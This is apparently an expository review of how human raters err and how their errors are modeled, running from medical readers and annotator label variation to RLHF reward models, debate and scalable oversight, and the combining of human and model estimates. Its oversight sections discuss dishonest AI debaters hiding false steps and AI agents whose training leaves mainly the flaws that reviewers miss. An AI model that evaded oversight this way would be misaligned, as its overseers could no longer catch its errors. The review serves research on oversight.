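People may not be much more independent. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) compared ten people who classified the same 1,280 images, in which the texture of one object covered the shape of another. It measured error consistency, which is 0 when two people are right and wrong on the same images only as often as chance predicts, and 1 when they always are. The average between two people was 0.33. When two people are equally accurate, error consistency equals the correlation of their errors, so on such images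 no crowd would be worth more than about three independent people. The figure is a rough guide at best, because the images were meant to confuse and appeared for only a fifth of a second, and *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) warns that the measure is noisy. But a correlation of one third would lower the chance of disease after two yeses from 88% to 66%.

Errors that raters share are difficult to detect without the true answers. *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) proposes adding a fourth rater, which gives four groups of three. If the groups imply different error rates for the same rater, the errors are probably correlated. The test worked on software classifiers, but four raters who all share one bias equally would pass it, because every group would give the same wrong estimates. *JABER* (2026), a method for checking labels from people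 and language models, considers two explanations for any agreement, that the label is right and that the judges share a bias, and updates both as new judgments come in. It can't tell which explanation is correct unless some of those judgments come from a source without the bias. A small set of cases with verified answers seems the safest such source.

### Correcting one person's confidence from a few cases

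A confusion matrix treats every "yes" from a doctor alike. If she also states her confidence, the developer can look up how often she was right when she claimed 90% and use that figure in place of her stated 90%. Epping and colleagues' fitted curves were a smooth version of this lookup.

A person's observed accuracy is an unreliable guide when it comes from few cases. Suppose a doctor has made ten claims at 90% confidence and six were right. Her record suggests that such claims are right 60% of the time, but a doctor whose true rate was 80% would still get six or fewer right in about 12% of sets of ten.

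A hierarchical model deals with this by borrowing information from her colleagues. It treats each person's accuracy as a draw from a group, and estimates from the data both the group's average and how much its members differ. The estimate for one person is then roughly

$$\frac{k + m\,\bar{p}}{n + m},$$

where she was right k times out of n, the group's average is p̄, and the group's record counts as m extra cases. The more alike the colleagues are, the larger m is. If they average 80% at this level of confidence and typically differ from one another by about 9 percentage points, m is about 20, and the doctor's "90%" becomes (6 + 16)/(10 + 20) = 73%. If she keeps up the same record over 100 claims, it becomes 63%, since her own cases now outweigh the group's.

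In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) fitted a model with this structure to annotators' labels, but not to their stated confidence. Such a model can only be as good as the cases used to fit it, and in a hospital those cases can be flawed in several ways.

A new doctor has no recorded cases, so the model assigns her the group's average error rate. This is sensible if she resembles her colleagues. If she trained elsewhere or reads a different kind of scan, the estimate may be badly wrong, and there are no past cases to check it against.

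When a disease is rare, the estimate of how often a reader misses it improves slowly. The Dutch radiologists each read at least 10,000 mammograms a year, but only about 87 of those would come from women with cancer. If a reader caught 71% of them, her sensitivity could plausibly lie between 62% and 81%, so a year of screening would not distinguish a rather weak reader from a good one.

A person's errors can also take years to discover. Coolen and colleagues had to wait for the next screen, two years later, to count the cancers that both readers missed. By then each radiologist had read another 20,000 mammograms, and her error rates might have changed. False alarms are discovered sooner because recalled women have further tests, so a model updated too early will account for a reader's false alarms more fully than her misses.

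Some systems choose which expert to ask and learn only about the one they chose. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem when experts come and go and their reliability drifts, for example with fatigue. Its algorithm sometimes picks an expert at random, so that it keeps learning about experts it would otherwise ignore.

### Disagreement that is not error

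All these methods count a departure from the true answer as a mistake. This can be justified for a tumor, where a biopsy can establish the true answer. But for many other labels, two careful people can give different but defensible answers, which researchers call human label variation. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) distinguishes error from variation by the reason for the label. Carelessness, misread instructions and interface faults produce errors, while real ambiguity and differences of opinion produce variation. The paper reports that over 30% of the examples in two collections of preferences between AI answers contain disagreement, and that pure error accounts for less than a quarter of these cases.

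CIFAR-10H is a well-known record of how people disagree about images. For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) had 2,571 people sort 10,000 tiny photographs into ten categories, and collected 511,400 judgments, about 51 per image. They then trained image classifiers on either the full spread of votes or the single official label. Training on the full spread raised accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on ordinary test images and by two percentage points on the most unfamiliar ones. It also made the models much less confident when they were wrong. These results show that the votes contain useful information, but not that the minority was right. Each photograph shows one real object, so someone who calls a blurry deer a horse has still made a mistake, even if it is understandable.

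Language offers better examples of legitimate variation. "There is a bird in a cage that can talk" could mean that the bird can talk or that the cage can. For the VariErr dataset, four annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another for 500 pairs, and explained each label. *EVADE* (2025) describes how the dataset's creators then separated error from variation. Two months later, the annotators judged whether each explanation supported its label, without knowing who had written it. An annotator who rejected her own earlier reasoning had probably made an error. If she accepted it but a colleague rejected it, the two had probably read the sentences differently.

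Chew and colleagues analyzed these labels using two definitions of error. They first counted any departure from the consensus as an error, which gave a typical label about an 18% chance of being wrong. They estimated that this chance would rise to about 32% for an item one standard deviation harder than average, but only to about 23% for an annotator one standard deviation less reliable than average. They then counted as errors only the labels that the annotator herself later rejected. Under this definition, the item made almost no difference, but a one-standard-deviation drop in annotator reliability raised the chance of error from about 7% to 21%. The estimates of how much annotators differ are rough because there were only four of them. Still, the definition of error affects whether errors seem to come mainly from hard items or from annotators applying different standards.

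Pooling annotators' ratings can therefore hide real disagreement. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, applied the Dawid-Skene method to ratings of whether chatbot conversations were safe. In one dataset, where over 100 people rated each conversation, the method assigned more than 99% probability to a single answer on 98% of the conversations. It accounted for the disagreement by estimating that raters recognized a safe conversation only 50% to 61% of the time, little better than chance. Kohli points out that it is unfair to fault the method for this if there really is one right answer, since finding that answer is its job. But a developer who saw only its output would not know that the raters had disagreed.

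Keeping a separate record for each annotator leaves less data per person, so chance affects each record more, and a careless annotator can be mistaken for one with an unusual point of view. Chew and colleagues warn that even a stable pattern of agreement between two people doesn't prove they hold a distinct and valid interpretation, because they may have learned the same shortcut or read the same guidelines. Measuring disagreement also requires many annotators. On sentence pairs like those in VariErr, Kohli found that about ten annotators per item were enough to train a model to match the overall split of opinion, but the model needed 20 to 50 to learn which items divide people.

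When a later test will show the correct answer, it makes sense to pool the cases and estimate each reader's errors by comparing their answers with the results. A developer should at least keep the individual answers if there will be no such test, as with the psychiatrists whose ratings followed different clinical philosophies, because nobody can recover those answers from an average.

### What cognitive models add

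An error table records how often a person is wrong but not why. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates two causes. It assumes that each scan produces an impression of some strength, that diseased scans produce stronger impressions on average, and that the reader says "yes" above some threshold. How well she can tell the two kinds of scan apart is

$$d' = z(\text{sensitivity}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate}),$$

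where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. The radiologist in the first table has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, so d′ = 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12. A colleague with 90% and 20% has exactly the same d′. A "yes" from her means only a 33% chance of disease at 10% prevalence, against 47% for the first reader, but she is no worse at reading scans. She has a lower threshold, and an instruction about when to recall patients may be all she needs. A reader with a low d′ would need training or better images.

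The theory also predicts how a reader's errors would change if she changed her threshold, which an error table cannot do. If the first radiologist raised her threshold enough to halve her false-alarm rate to 5%, her sensitivity should fall to about 68%. This holds only if impressions follow two bell curves of equal width, which a developer would have to check.

Other models add the difficulty of the case. GLAD, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes as an extension of the Dawid-Skene method, gives each person an ability α and each item an easiness β, and sets the chance of a right answer at

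$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha\beta}}.$$

A reader with an ability of 2 is right 95% of the time on an item with an easiness of 1.5, but only 60% of the time when the easiness is 0.2. Such differences in difficulty explain some of the mistakes that readers share. If half the scans are of each kind, two such readers will both be wrong on about 8% of scans, even if neither influences the other. Their average error rates alone would suggest 5%.

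Attention and response time can help explain an individual mistake. Peterson and colleagues showed each participant an obvious image after every 20 judgments, and excluded the 14 people who scored below 75% on these. A mistake on an obvious image suggests that the person wasn't looking, while a mistake on a blurry one is only weak evidence of inattention. Models of response time assume that a person gathers noisy evidence until there is enough to decide. Under these models, a slow answer suggests a hard case, and a very quick mistake suggests haste.

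It is much less clear whether such models can predict who will err on a new case. Chew and colleagues tried to predict when annotators would depart from the consensus, using measurable features of the text such as sentence length and shared words. The only feature with a significant effect was whether a negation appeared in just one of the two sentences, and that effect was small. Ambiguity was a far better predictor, associated with about nine times the odds of error, but they derived it from the annotators' own labels, so it would not be available for unlabeled items.

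A developer also can't assume that people fail where software fails. In Geirhos and colleagues' experiment, the error consistency between people and a standard image classifier was only 0.07, compared with 0.33 between two people. Another person's mistakes therefore predicted which images someone would get wrong better than the classifier's mistakes did. Those networks are now old, and newer ones may err more like people.

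## Correcting for error in the feedback that trains AI

When raters choose the better of two chatbot answers, there may be no test, like a biopsy in medicine, to show who was right. The developer then has to train on their choices without knowing which ones were mistakes.

### From comparisons to a reward

Developers use these choices to build a reward model, a program that scores any answer, and then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly. Because the raters don't give scores themselves, developers assume a formula that links scores to choices and adjust the scores until the formula best fits the choices.

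The usual formula assumes Boltzmann rationality, which means that people pick the better option more reliably the further ahead it is. If answers A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, the chance that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (r_A - r_B)}}.$$

The rationality parameter β describes how reliable the rater is. At β = 0 she chooses between answers at random, and at a very high β she picks the better one nearly every time.

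If 73% of raters prefer A, the formula matches that share whenever β times the reward gap is 1. A β of 1 with a gap of 1 fits as well as a β of 2 with a gap of 0.5, so we can't tell from the choices alone how much of the preference is due to A being better and how much to raters reliably noticing the difference.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that developers usually fix β at one value for every rater and comparison. This is harmless if all raters are equally reliable, because a wrong β then scales every gap by the same factor and leaves the ranking of answers unchanged. When reliability varies, a single β distorts some gaps more than others. If 73% of specialists with a β of 2 prefer one answer, the true gap is 0.5. If 73% of students with a β of 0.5 prefer another, the true gap is 2. A developer who sets β to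 1 would record a gap of 1 in both cases, although the students' true gap is four times the specialists'.

### Why more data does not cure a bias

If the better answer leads by 0.3 and β is 1, only 57% of raters will prefer it. But the raters' mistakes are random, so the better answer will come out ahead in a large enough sample.

Now suppose that raters add 0.5 to any answer written in confident prose, and that the worse answer is the confident one. It appears to lead by 0.2, so it wins 55% of comparisons. The majority would favor the worse answer about 82% of the time in samples of 100 comparisons, and 99.9% of the time in samples of 1,000. More data therefore makes the developer surer of the wrong ranking, and the chatbot learns to sound confident on every subject. Lowering β for all raters doesn't help, because it changes the size of the fitted gap but not which answer is ahead.

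A developer who knew the size of the bias could subtract it. To measure it, the developer could show raters two versions of the same answer, one confident and one hedged. With a bias of 0.5, 62% of raters would choose the confident version, and the developer could calculate the bias from that figure. But this assumes that confidence is worth nothing to the reader. Someone deciding whether to call an ambulance may want a direct answer, and the 62% would then reflect a preference that needs no correction. The developer couldn't tell from the comparisons alone whether they reflected a bias or a preference.

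### The impossibility result

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this difficulty is general. They describe a person using a reward R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which represents how she turns wants into actions, including all her biases. An observer sees only her behavior, π = p(R).

For any reward, some planner produces exactly the behavior that the observer saw. One such planner ignores the reward and always does what the observed person did. Behavior alone therefore cannot rule out any reward. Watching the person for longer doesn't help, because the theorem holds even if the observer knows what she would do in every situation.

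When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, but that fails here too. Suppose a rater picks a confident wrong answer over a hedged right one. The sensible explanation is that she wants correct answers and the confident wording swayed her. But she might instead want exactly what she chose and have chosen perfectly. She might want nothing and choose out of habit. Or she might want wrong answers and have a planner that treats every wish as its opposite.

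Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. The "chose perfectly" and "habit" explanations are among the shortest, since they need little more than a record of what she did. They argue, without a formal proof, that the sensible explanation is longer because it has to specify how strongly each bias affects her. The last explanation is about as long as the sensible one, since it only adds two minus signs.

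Software also needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, a belief about what people want or what counts as rational that no observation could supply. People judge each other's mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share many such assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann see "no reason for despair" and hope that a few modest assumptions will let software infer the rest from data.

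### How much an assumption buys

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested this hope on simulated people moving around a small grid in search of rewards. Some looked only a few steps ahead, some gave in to nearby temptations, and others misjudged risks. The researchers trained a neural network to infer both how each simulated person planned and what they wanted, then measured how much of the maximum reward an AI would collect if it acted on what the network had inferred.

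| What the developer assumes | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Nothing about how rational the person is | 2.6% |
| The person is always optimal | 67.0% |
| The person is Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| The person is close to optimal, with biases to be learned | 86.4% |
| The person's rewards are known in 7,000 of 8,000 tasks | 89.5% |

A mild assumption therefore made a large difference in this setting. But when the simulated person was optimal, the neural networks collected about 87% of the reward, compared with 98.1% for an exact planning calculation. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the biases, though better networks could change that.

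For a chatbot, the equivalent of known rewards would be a set of questions with verified answers. The developer could measure how often confident prose misled raters on those questions and correct for this in ratings of other questions. That works only if the raters' bias is the same on both sets, but Shah and colleagues expect people to have different biases in different tasks.

Chan, Critch and Dragan found in *Human irrationality* (2021) that using the wrong model of a simulated person hurt inferences about what the person wanted far more than the person's irrationality did. In one of their examples, a person who plans only a few steps ahead walks to a small reward nearby without noticing a larger one farther off. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that she doesn't much want the larger one.

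*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proved that very mild errors in the assumed model of behavior can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the Boltzmann rationality model is robust to several kinds of mistake, but not to even a slight one about how heavily the person discounts the future. These theorems concern sequences of actions. A single choice between two finished answers involves less planning, so inferring reward from it may be less sensitive to such errors.

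People are sometimes still learning what they like, as when a viewer samples several kinds of film before settling on thrillers. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied what an observer can infer from such a person. If the observer assumes only that, on average, her choices become nearly as good as the best option, he can learn which option is best for her but not how much she values the others. To learn those values, he needs a stronger assumption, such as that she is Boltzmann-rational and her beliefs approach the truth.

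An observer could also run an experiment on the person. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) consider a user who repeatedly picks among options while software records only her choices. If she mistakes a fifth of failures for successes, an option that works 50% of the time seems to her to work 60% of the time. She then behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose option does work 60% of the time, and classifiers trained to tell the two users apart were right 50% of the time.

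Confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence that fits what one already believes, can be easier to expose. If the software makes the user's favorite option fail repeatedly, an unbiased user gives it up, while a biased one explains the failures away. In simulations, the test took 16 to 27 rounds. Biechy and colleagues say that so many failures would drive real users away, and that developers should never fabricate outcomes. The test can also miss a bias that doesn't depend on the user's beliefs, such as the misperception in the previous example.

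### Giving unreliable comparisons less weight

Horter and colleagues leave the bias in the data and try to reduce its influence. They use a language model as a judge, which estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias affected a rater's choice. They then give that comparison its own rationality parameter:

$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\theta - D)}}.$$

Here θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a choice with a 20% chance of bias gets a β of 0.95, and one with a 90% chance gets 0.02. A comparison with a β near zero has almost no effect on the reward model.

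β is estimated for the answer a rater chose, so two raters can get different values on the same question. In one puzzle, people read about Linda, a former student activist, and say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most pick the second, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Raters who make this mistake get a low β and those who answer correctly get a high one, so the developer keeps the good answers to hard questions.

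The more common a bias is, the further β has to fall for the biased choices. Suppose four raters compare the same two answers, and three make the biased choice. If all four choices share one β, the fitted reward favors the biased answer. If each choice has its own β, the reward favors the sound answer only when the β on the sound choice is more than three times the β on each biased one. A β of 0.95 for the sound choice and 0.02 for each biased one meets this condition, but 0.6 and 0.3 do not, even though the judge correctly identified the biased choices.

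Horter and colleagues tested the method on questions that psychologists and computer scientists designed to trigger cognitive biases. They paired a sound answer with a biased one for each question and simulated raters who preferred the biased answer in a fixed share of comparisons. On the larger collection, with 2,900 test questions, a small language model chose the sound answer 42.4% of the time before this training. Afterward, its accuracy depended heavily on how the developer set β.

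| Biased choices for each sound one | Sound answers with β fixed at 1 | Sound answers with β varied |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

When biased choices outnumbered sound ones three to one, other fixed values of β and randomly assigned values did about as badly as a β of 1. On a smaller collection, the method scored 49.2% and fixed values scored 9% to 10%, but with only 21 test questions, the method's improvement over the untrained model was not statistically significant. The method made no significant difference on a general test of truthfulness.

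These large effects depend on how well the judge recognizes each bias. For the 21 kinds of bias that the judge recognized more than 85% of the time, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four kinds where it was close to guessing, accuracy rose by one point at most. The judge also needed 20 labeled examples of each bias, because on some kinds it consistently pointed to the wrong answer. Horter and colleagues added noise to the judge's estimates and report that the weights still did more good than harm, but that test compared the weights themselves, not the accuracy of models trained with them.

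The raters were simulated, and psychologists have studied the biases involved for decades. Language models pick up many human biases in training, so a judge may share some of those it is supposed to detect. On the smaller collection, the judge identified the biased answer 98% of the time, so a developer with such a judge might do just as well training on its choices alone, without the raters. The main comparisons do not include this option, so it is unclear how much the human feedback contributed.

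Armstrong and Mindermann's result also applies to this method, because the developer's normative assumption is now in the judge's instructions on what counts as a bias. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism in letting a language model overrule what people say they want. They defend the method on the ground that they reinterpret choices only where long-running experiments have shown people to be less rational. That defense is strong for the Linda puzzle, which has a right answer, and weaker for a preference for confident prose.

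Down-weighting also discards information without replacing it. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) instead ask the person about whatever they neglected. For example, someone teaching a robot to carry a mug of coffee might steer it away from the laptop but pay little attention to how close the mug comes to people. The robot's software gives each aspect of the task its own β, finds the neglected aspect, and asks the person to choose between two movements that differ mainly in that aspect. It also explains what to focus on. In simulation, choosing questions this way beat the standard method by up to 30.8% when the person answered only a few. In a study with real users, both the targeted questions and the explanations improved what the robot learned.

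### When the system knows more than the rater

All these corrections require a developer or a judge who can recognize a mistake. That becomes harder when the system knows more than the people rating it. A rater who can't follow two mathematical proofs may prefer the one that looks tidier, and telling her to pay attention to correctness won't help. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI on tasks they can't reliably judge unaided.

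The leading proposal is debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues put forward in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person decides which one won. Proponents hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose, so that a judge who couldn't have found the flaw herself can recognize it once an opponent points it out. If so, training the systems to win should reward honesty.

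Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge asks it questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews several experiments in which judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. But *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) objects that most of the encouraging results come from settings where the judge cannot see the reference material. Debate may help in those settings simply because the debaters quote from a text the judge hasn't read, whereas a judge who has all the material but can't understand it faces a different problem.

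More recent results are mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), people corrected their judgments through debate on questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries. In one comparison with AI judges, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 85% to 90% but lowered that of Claude Sonnet 4 from 85% to 79%, although the drop could be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of four oversight games. Debate did best in that comparison, but success in all four games fell as the supervised system grew stronger.

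Debate also has a theoretical weakness, the obfuscated argument problem. A dishonest debater can split a false claim into so many steps that even an equally capable opponent can't find the faulty one. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) offers a protocol that deals with this for problems whose answers don't change too much when a few judgments do, and proves that no protocol can do better without assuming more about the structure of human judgments.

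The guarantees in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the human judge carries out the check wrongly. Each application has to supply both rates. If they are 10% and 5%, a false claim gets through one check at most 15% of the time, and through three independent checks about 0.3% of the time. But if the judge always makes the same mistake on the same 5% of claims, at least 5% of false claims get through however many times she repeats the check.

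### Designing for errors in unknown places

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a debate that tolerates some systematic mistakes. It assumes that human judges are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. One debater, Alice, argues that a claim is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute her. Bob may also choose up to a fraction ε of the questions and replace the human answers to them with anything he likes.

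If there are 1,000 possible questions and ε is 1%, Bob can rewrite ten answers. An argument that depends on a single chain of five answers will fail, because Bob needs to change only one. If Alice has 11 arguments that share no questions, and each is enough to prove her claim, Bob can't break them all. When both debaters play perfectly, Alice wins only if her case would survive any pattern of human error up to that limit, so the protocol never has to identify the actual mistakes.

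The guarantee depends on which questions are used to measure the fraction people get wrong. People may be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could steer toward strange questions that fall mostly within that 1%. Irving notes that developers can observe which questions the debaters raise, but they would still be assuming that people answer those questions well.

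Commenting on the proposal, Wei Dai asked how anyone could choose ε. Many important questions have no known answers to check people's answers against, so experiments can't measure how often people are wrong. He also suspected that the rule makes Bob too strong, because any one claim depends on a tiny share of all possible questions. For example, whether a drug is safe might depend on 50 questions out of a million. An ε of 0.1% would let Bob change 1,000 answers, including all 50, and Alice would lose even if people had answered every one correctly.

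Irving replied that developers can sometimes choose ε by comparing ordinary answers with more accurate ones, obtained by using larger teams, more expertise and more time. Otherwise they could raise ε until the system stops making useful progress, then lower it slightly. He concedes that this "isn't amazing". It would protect against as much human error as possible while still allowing useful progress, which may be less than people actually make.

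### Confirmation bias in human reviewers

In an influential 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, people who chatted with a language model answered difficult questions more accurately than either people or the model alone. This seemed to show that even a simple form of oversight works. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the transcripts. On the factual questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that ended in a right answer and 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong one, and they did best when they sent none. Recchia and colleagues suspect that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's.

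That strategy can produce good scores without real checking. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of a set of two-choice questions and guesses the rest, so she scores 70% on average. If she instead defers to a model that is right 75% of the time whenever she doesn't know, the pair scores 85%. But she catches none of the model's errors on the other 60%, and she no longer improves the pair's score once the model knows everything she knows.

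In a preliminary experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people difficult two-choice questions and let them chat with GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and participants who only chatted with it were right 69% of the time. Participants who also saw the model's arguments for both answers, a very short form of debate, scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

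The main experiment gave people much more time. In it, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and the invented language Lojban. For each question, participants first stated how confident they were in each of two answers. They then read an answer from GPT-4, knowing that the model was usually but not always right, and revised their confidence. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes and revised their confidence again. Half of the participants also received a list of research questions from GPT-4, intended to help them check its answer.

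GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Participants with the research questions scored 73% and those without them 74%, so anyone who had accepted all of GPT-4's answers would have done slightly better. In both groups, research made people more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, though by less than when it was right. One participant wrote that they had "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

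Recchia and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias. Some of the added confidence could be reasonable, since finding no contradiction is evidence for an answer. But it is good evidence only if the search would probably have exposed a mistake, and 20 minutes of reading about surgery may not be enough for a layperson to find one. GPT-4 also suggested research questions, but on the 12 questions it got wrong, experts thought only 39% of these suggestions were likely to lead a nonexpert toward the right answer.

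These results apply to simple forms of oversight with lay judges, and Recchia and colleagues did not test a full debate. Both models are also old. A stronger model would make fewer mistakes, but it would also give reviewers more reason to trust it when it was wrong.

### The errors that reviewers miss

Training on human approval may also leave mostly the mistakes that reviewers don't notice, because it removes the ones they notice and mark down. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) make this argument about plans to have AI agents research how to keep future AI systems safe.

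Suppose an agent's reports contain 100 flaws, of which reviewers can spot 80. Training removes 72 of those 80 and none of the other 20, leaving 28. The total has fallen by a factor of less than four, but the number reviewers find has fallen by a factor of ten, from 80 to eight, so the agent seems to have improved more than it has. The share of flaws that reviewers cannot spot has risen from 20% to 71%.

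Bowkis and colleagues add that agents may make mistakes unlike any that people make, and produce so much work that reviewers have to rush. Even correct reports can mislead when combined. If ten papers each have a 10% chance of wrongly suggesting that a system is safe, and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is one in ten billion. If they all depend on one assumption with a 5% chance of being false, the chance that all ten mislead is at least 5%.

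They doubt that existing forms of debate would solve this. Splitting a hard question into smaller ones helps if people judge the smaller ones better, but some of these will still require judgments on which experts disagree. Current protocols also combine the answers like steps in a proof, with no good way to account for uncertainties the answers share.

This is an argument about future systems, not an experimental finding. Today's agents still make many mistakes that people catch easily. In most sciences, repeated testing eventually exposes errors that reviewers miss. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research cannot count on this, because the first clear sign of a mistaken safety assessment could be harm from a system already in use. Researchers could test at least part of their central claim now by training agents on the approval of nonexperts and having experts count the remaining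 errors.

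## Combining an uncertain human judgment with a model's prediction

Better training data makes a model more accurate, but the person using it will still sometimes disagree with its predictions. The system then needs a rule for combining the two estimates.

### Override, average or multiply

Suppose a model estimates an 80% chance that an x-ray shows a bone spur, and a radiologist estimates 30%. Suppose also that half of all such x-rays show a spur, and that the model and the radiologist make their mistakes independently.

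Under an override rule, her answer replaces the model's. She thinks a spur is unlikely, so a form that accepts only yes or no records "absent", which discards both her doubt and everything the model detected. Averaging the two estimates gives 55%. Bayesian combination treats each estimate as a separate piece of evidence and multiplies the odds:

$$\frac{0.8}{0.2} \times \frac{0.3}{0.7} \approx 1.71.$$

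Odds of 1.71 to 1 are a 63% chance. This calculation uses her 30% without adjustment. If her past cases show that she is overconfident, the system can first move her estimate toward even odds, as Epping and colleagues do with their fitted curves. Halving her log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) turns her 30% into 40% and raises the combined chance to 72%.

| Rule | Chance of a bone spur |
|---|---|
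| Override with a yes-or-no answer | 0% ("absent") |
| Override with her probability | 30% |
| Average | 55% |
| Multiply the odds | 63% |
| Halve her log-odds, then multiply | 72% |

If both estimates were 80%, the average would still be 80%, but multiplying would give 94%, because two independent pieces of evidence are stronger than one. The rules also differ when the radiologist can't see the joint and answers 50%. Multiplying leaves the model's 80% unchanged, but averaging lowers it to 65% and an override replaces it with 50%, even though she has supplied no evidence.

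Multiplying the odds needs an adjustment when the finding is rare or common. If only 10% of x-rays show a spur, and both estimates already take this into account, the product counts the base rate twice. Dividing by the base-rate odds of 1 to 9 corrects this and gives odds of about 15 to 1, or 94%. This is higher than either estimate because the radiologist's 30% is three times the base rate, so it is also evidence of a spur.

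### Evidence counted twice

The radiologist and the model usually look at the same image, so their estimates partly rest on the same evidence. Multiplying then counts that evidence twice, and the system has to divide it out once. In the earlier example, half of x-rays show a spur. If the features that both the radiologist and the model noticed would alone justify odds of 2 to 1 in favor of a spur, the corrected odds are 1.71 ÷ 2 = 0.86, and the chance of a spur falls from 63% to 46%. If the shared features pointed the other way, at 1 to 2, the chance would rise to 77%. A developer can't tell which correction to make from the two estimates alone, and needs past cases with known answers that both the radiologist and the model judged.

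Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, measure overlap as the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. They prove that someone who ignores the overlap can make worse decisions with AI advice than without it, even if the advice contains some new information. In their model, an AI that improves by extracting more from the same sources keeps roughly the same overlap, while adding a new kind of sensor could reduce it. They did not test this mathematical argument on people.

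### When a person and a machine do better together

*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) examines when combining a person's judgment with a machine's prediction should help. Its model assumes that the person and the machine each form an internal score for every label, and that the right label tends to score higher. Both sets of scores are noisy, and the correlation between their noise is ρ. The machine reports a probability for every label, while the person reports only one label and low, medium or high confidence. The software that combines these reports learns how they relate to the scores from images with known answers, then infers the most likely label for new images.

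Let d_H and d_M measure how well the person and the machine separate the right label from the wrong ones, in units of the noise. The combined ability is then

$$d_{HM} = \sqrt{\frac{d_H^2 + d_M^2 - 2\rho\, d_H d_M}{1-\rho^2}}.$$

The table applies this formula to two-choice questions that a person alone gets right 80% of the time. It uses correlations that Steyvers and colleagues estimated for image labeling: 0.33 between a person and a machine, 0.62 between two people and 0.71 between two machines.

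| Machine alone | Person and machine | Two people | Two machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 81.1% | 82.5% | 71.5% |
| 80% | 84.9% | 82.5% | 81.9% |
| 95% | 95.3% | 82.5% | 96.2% |

The human-machine pair beats both alternatives only when the machine's accuracy is between about 75% and 88%. If the person's and the machine's errors were uncorrelated, that range would widen to 66% to 98%. A gap in accuracy between the two therefore matters less when they make different mistakes.

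Steyvers and colleagues reserve the word complementarity for cases where a human-AI pair beats both a pair of people and a pair of machines. This is a sensible standard for a hospital that could hire another radiologist or run another model. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* uses the more common standard, that the team should beat both the unaided person and the AI alone. All three rows of the table meet that standard, but in the last row the person adds only 0.3 percentage points, which may not be worth their time.

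To test the theory, Steyvers and colleagues had 145 people and five image classifiers label the same images, distorted with four levels of noise. They combined the answers afterward, so nobody saw a classifier's answer before giving their own. As the theory predicts, pairs of one person and one classifier were generally more accurate than pairs of two people or two classifiers when the person and the classifier were about equally accurate. People's confidence ratings also helped. On the noisiest images, adding them raised the mixed pairs' accuracy from 70.7% to 72.2%, or from 73.8% to 74.8% if the software also corrected for errors specific to each category.

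Later tests have had mixed results. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2025) replaced the Bayesian model with a simple regression, which multiplies each team member's confidence by a weight fitted to past answers and adds up the results. Because the regression fits all the weights together, it can give less weight to a member who mostly repeats the others.

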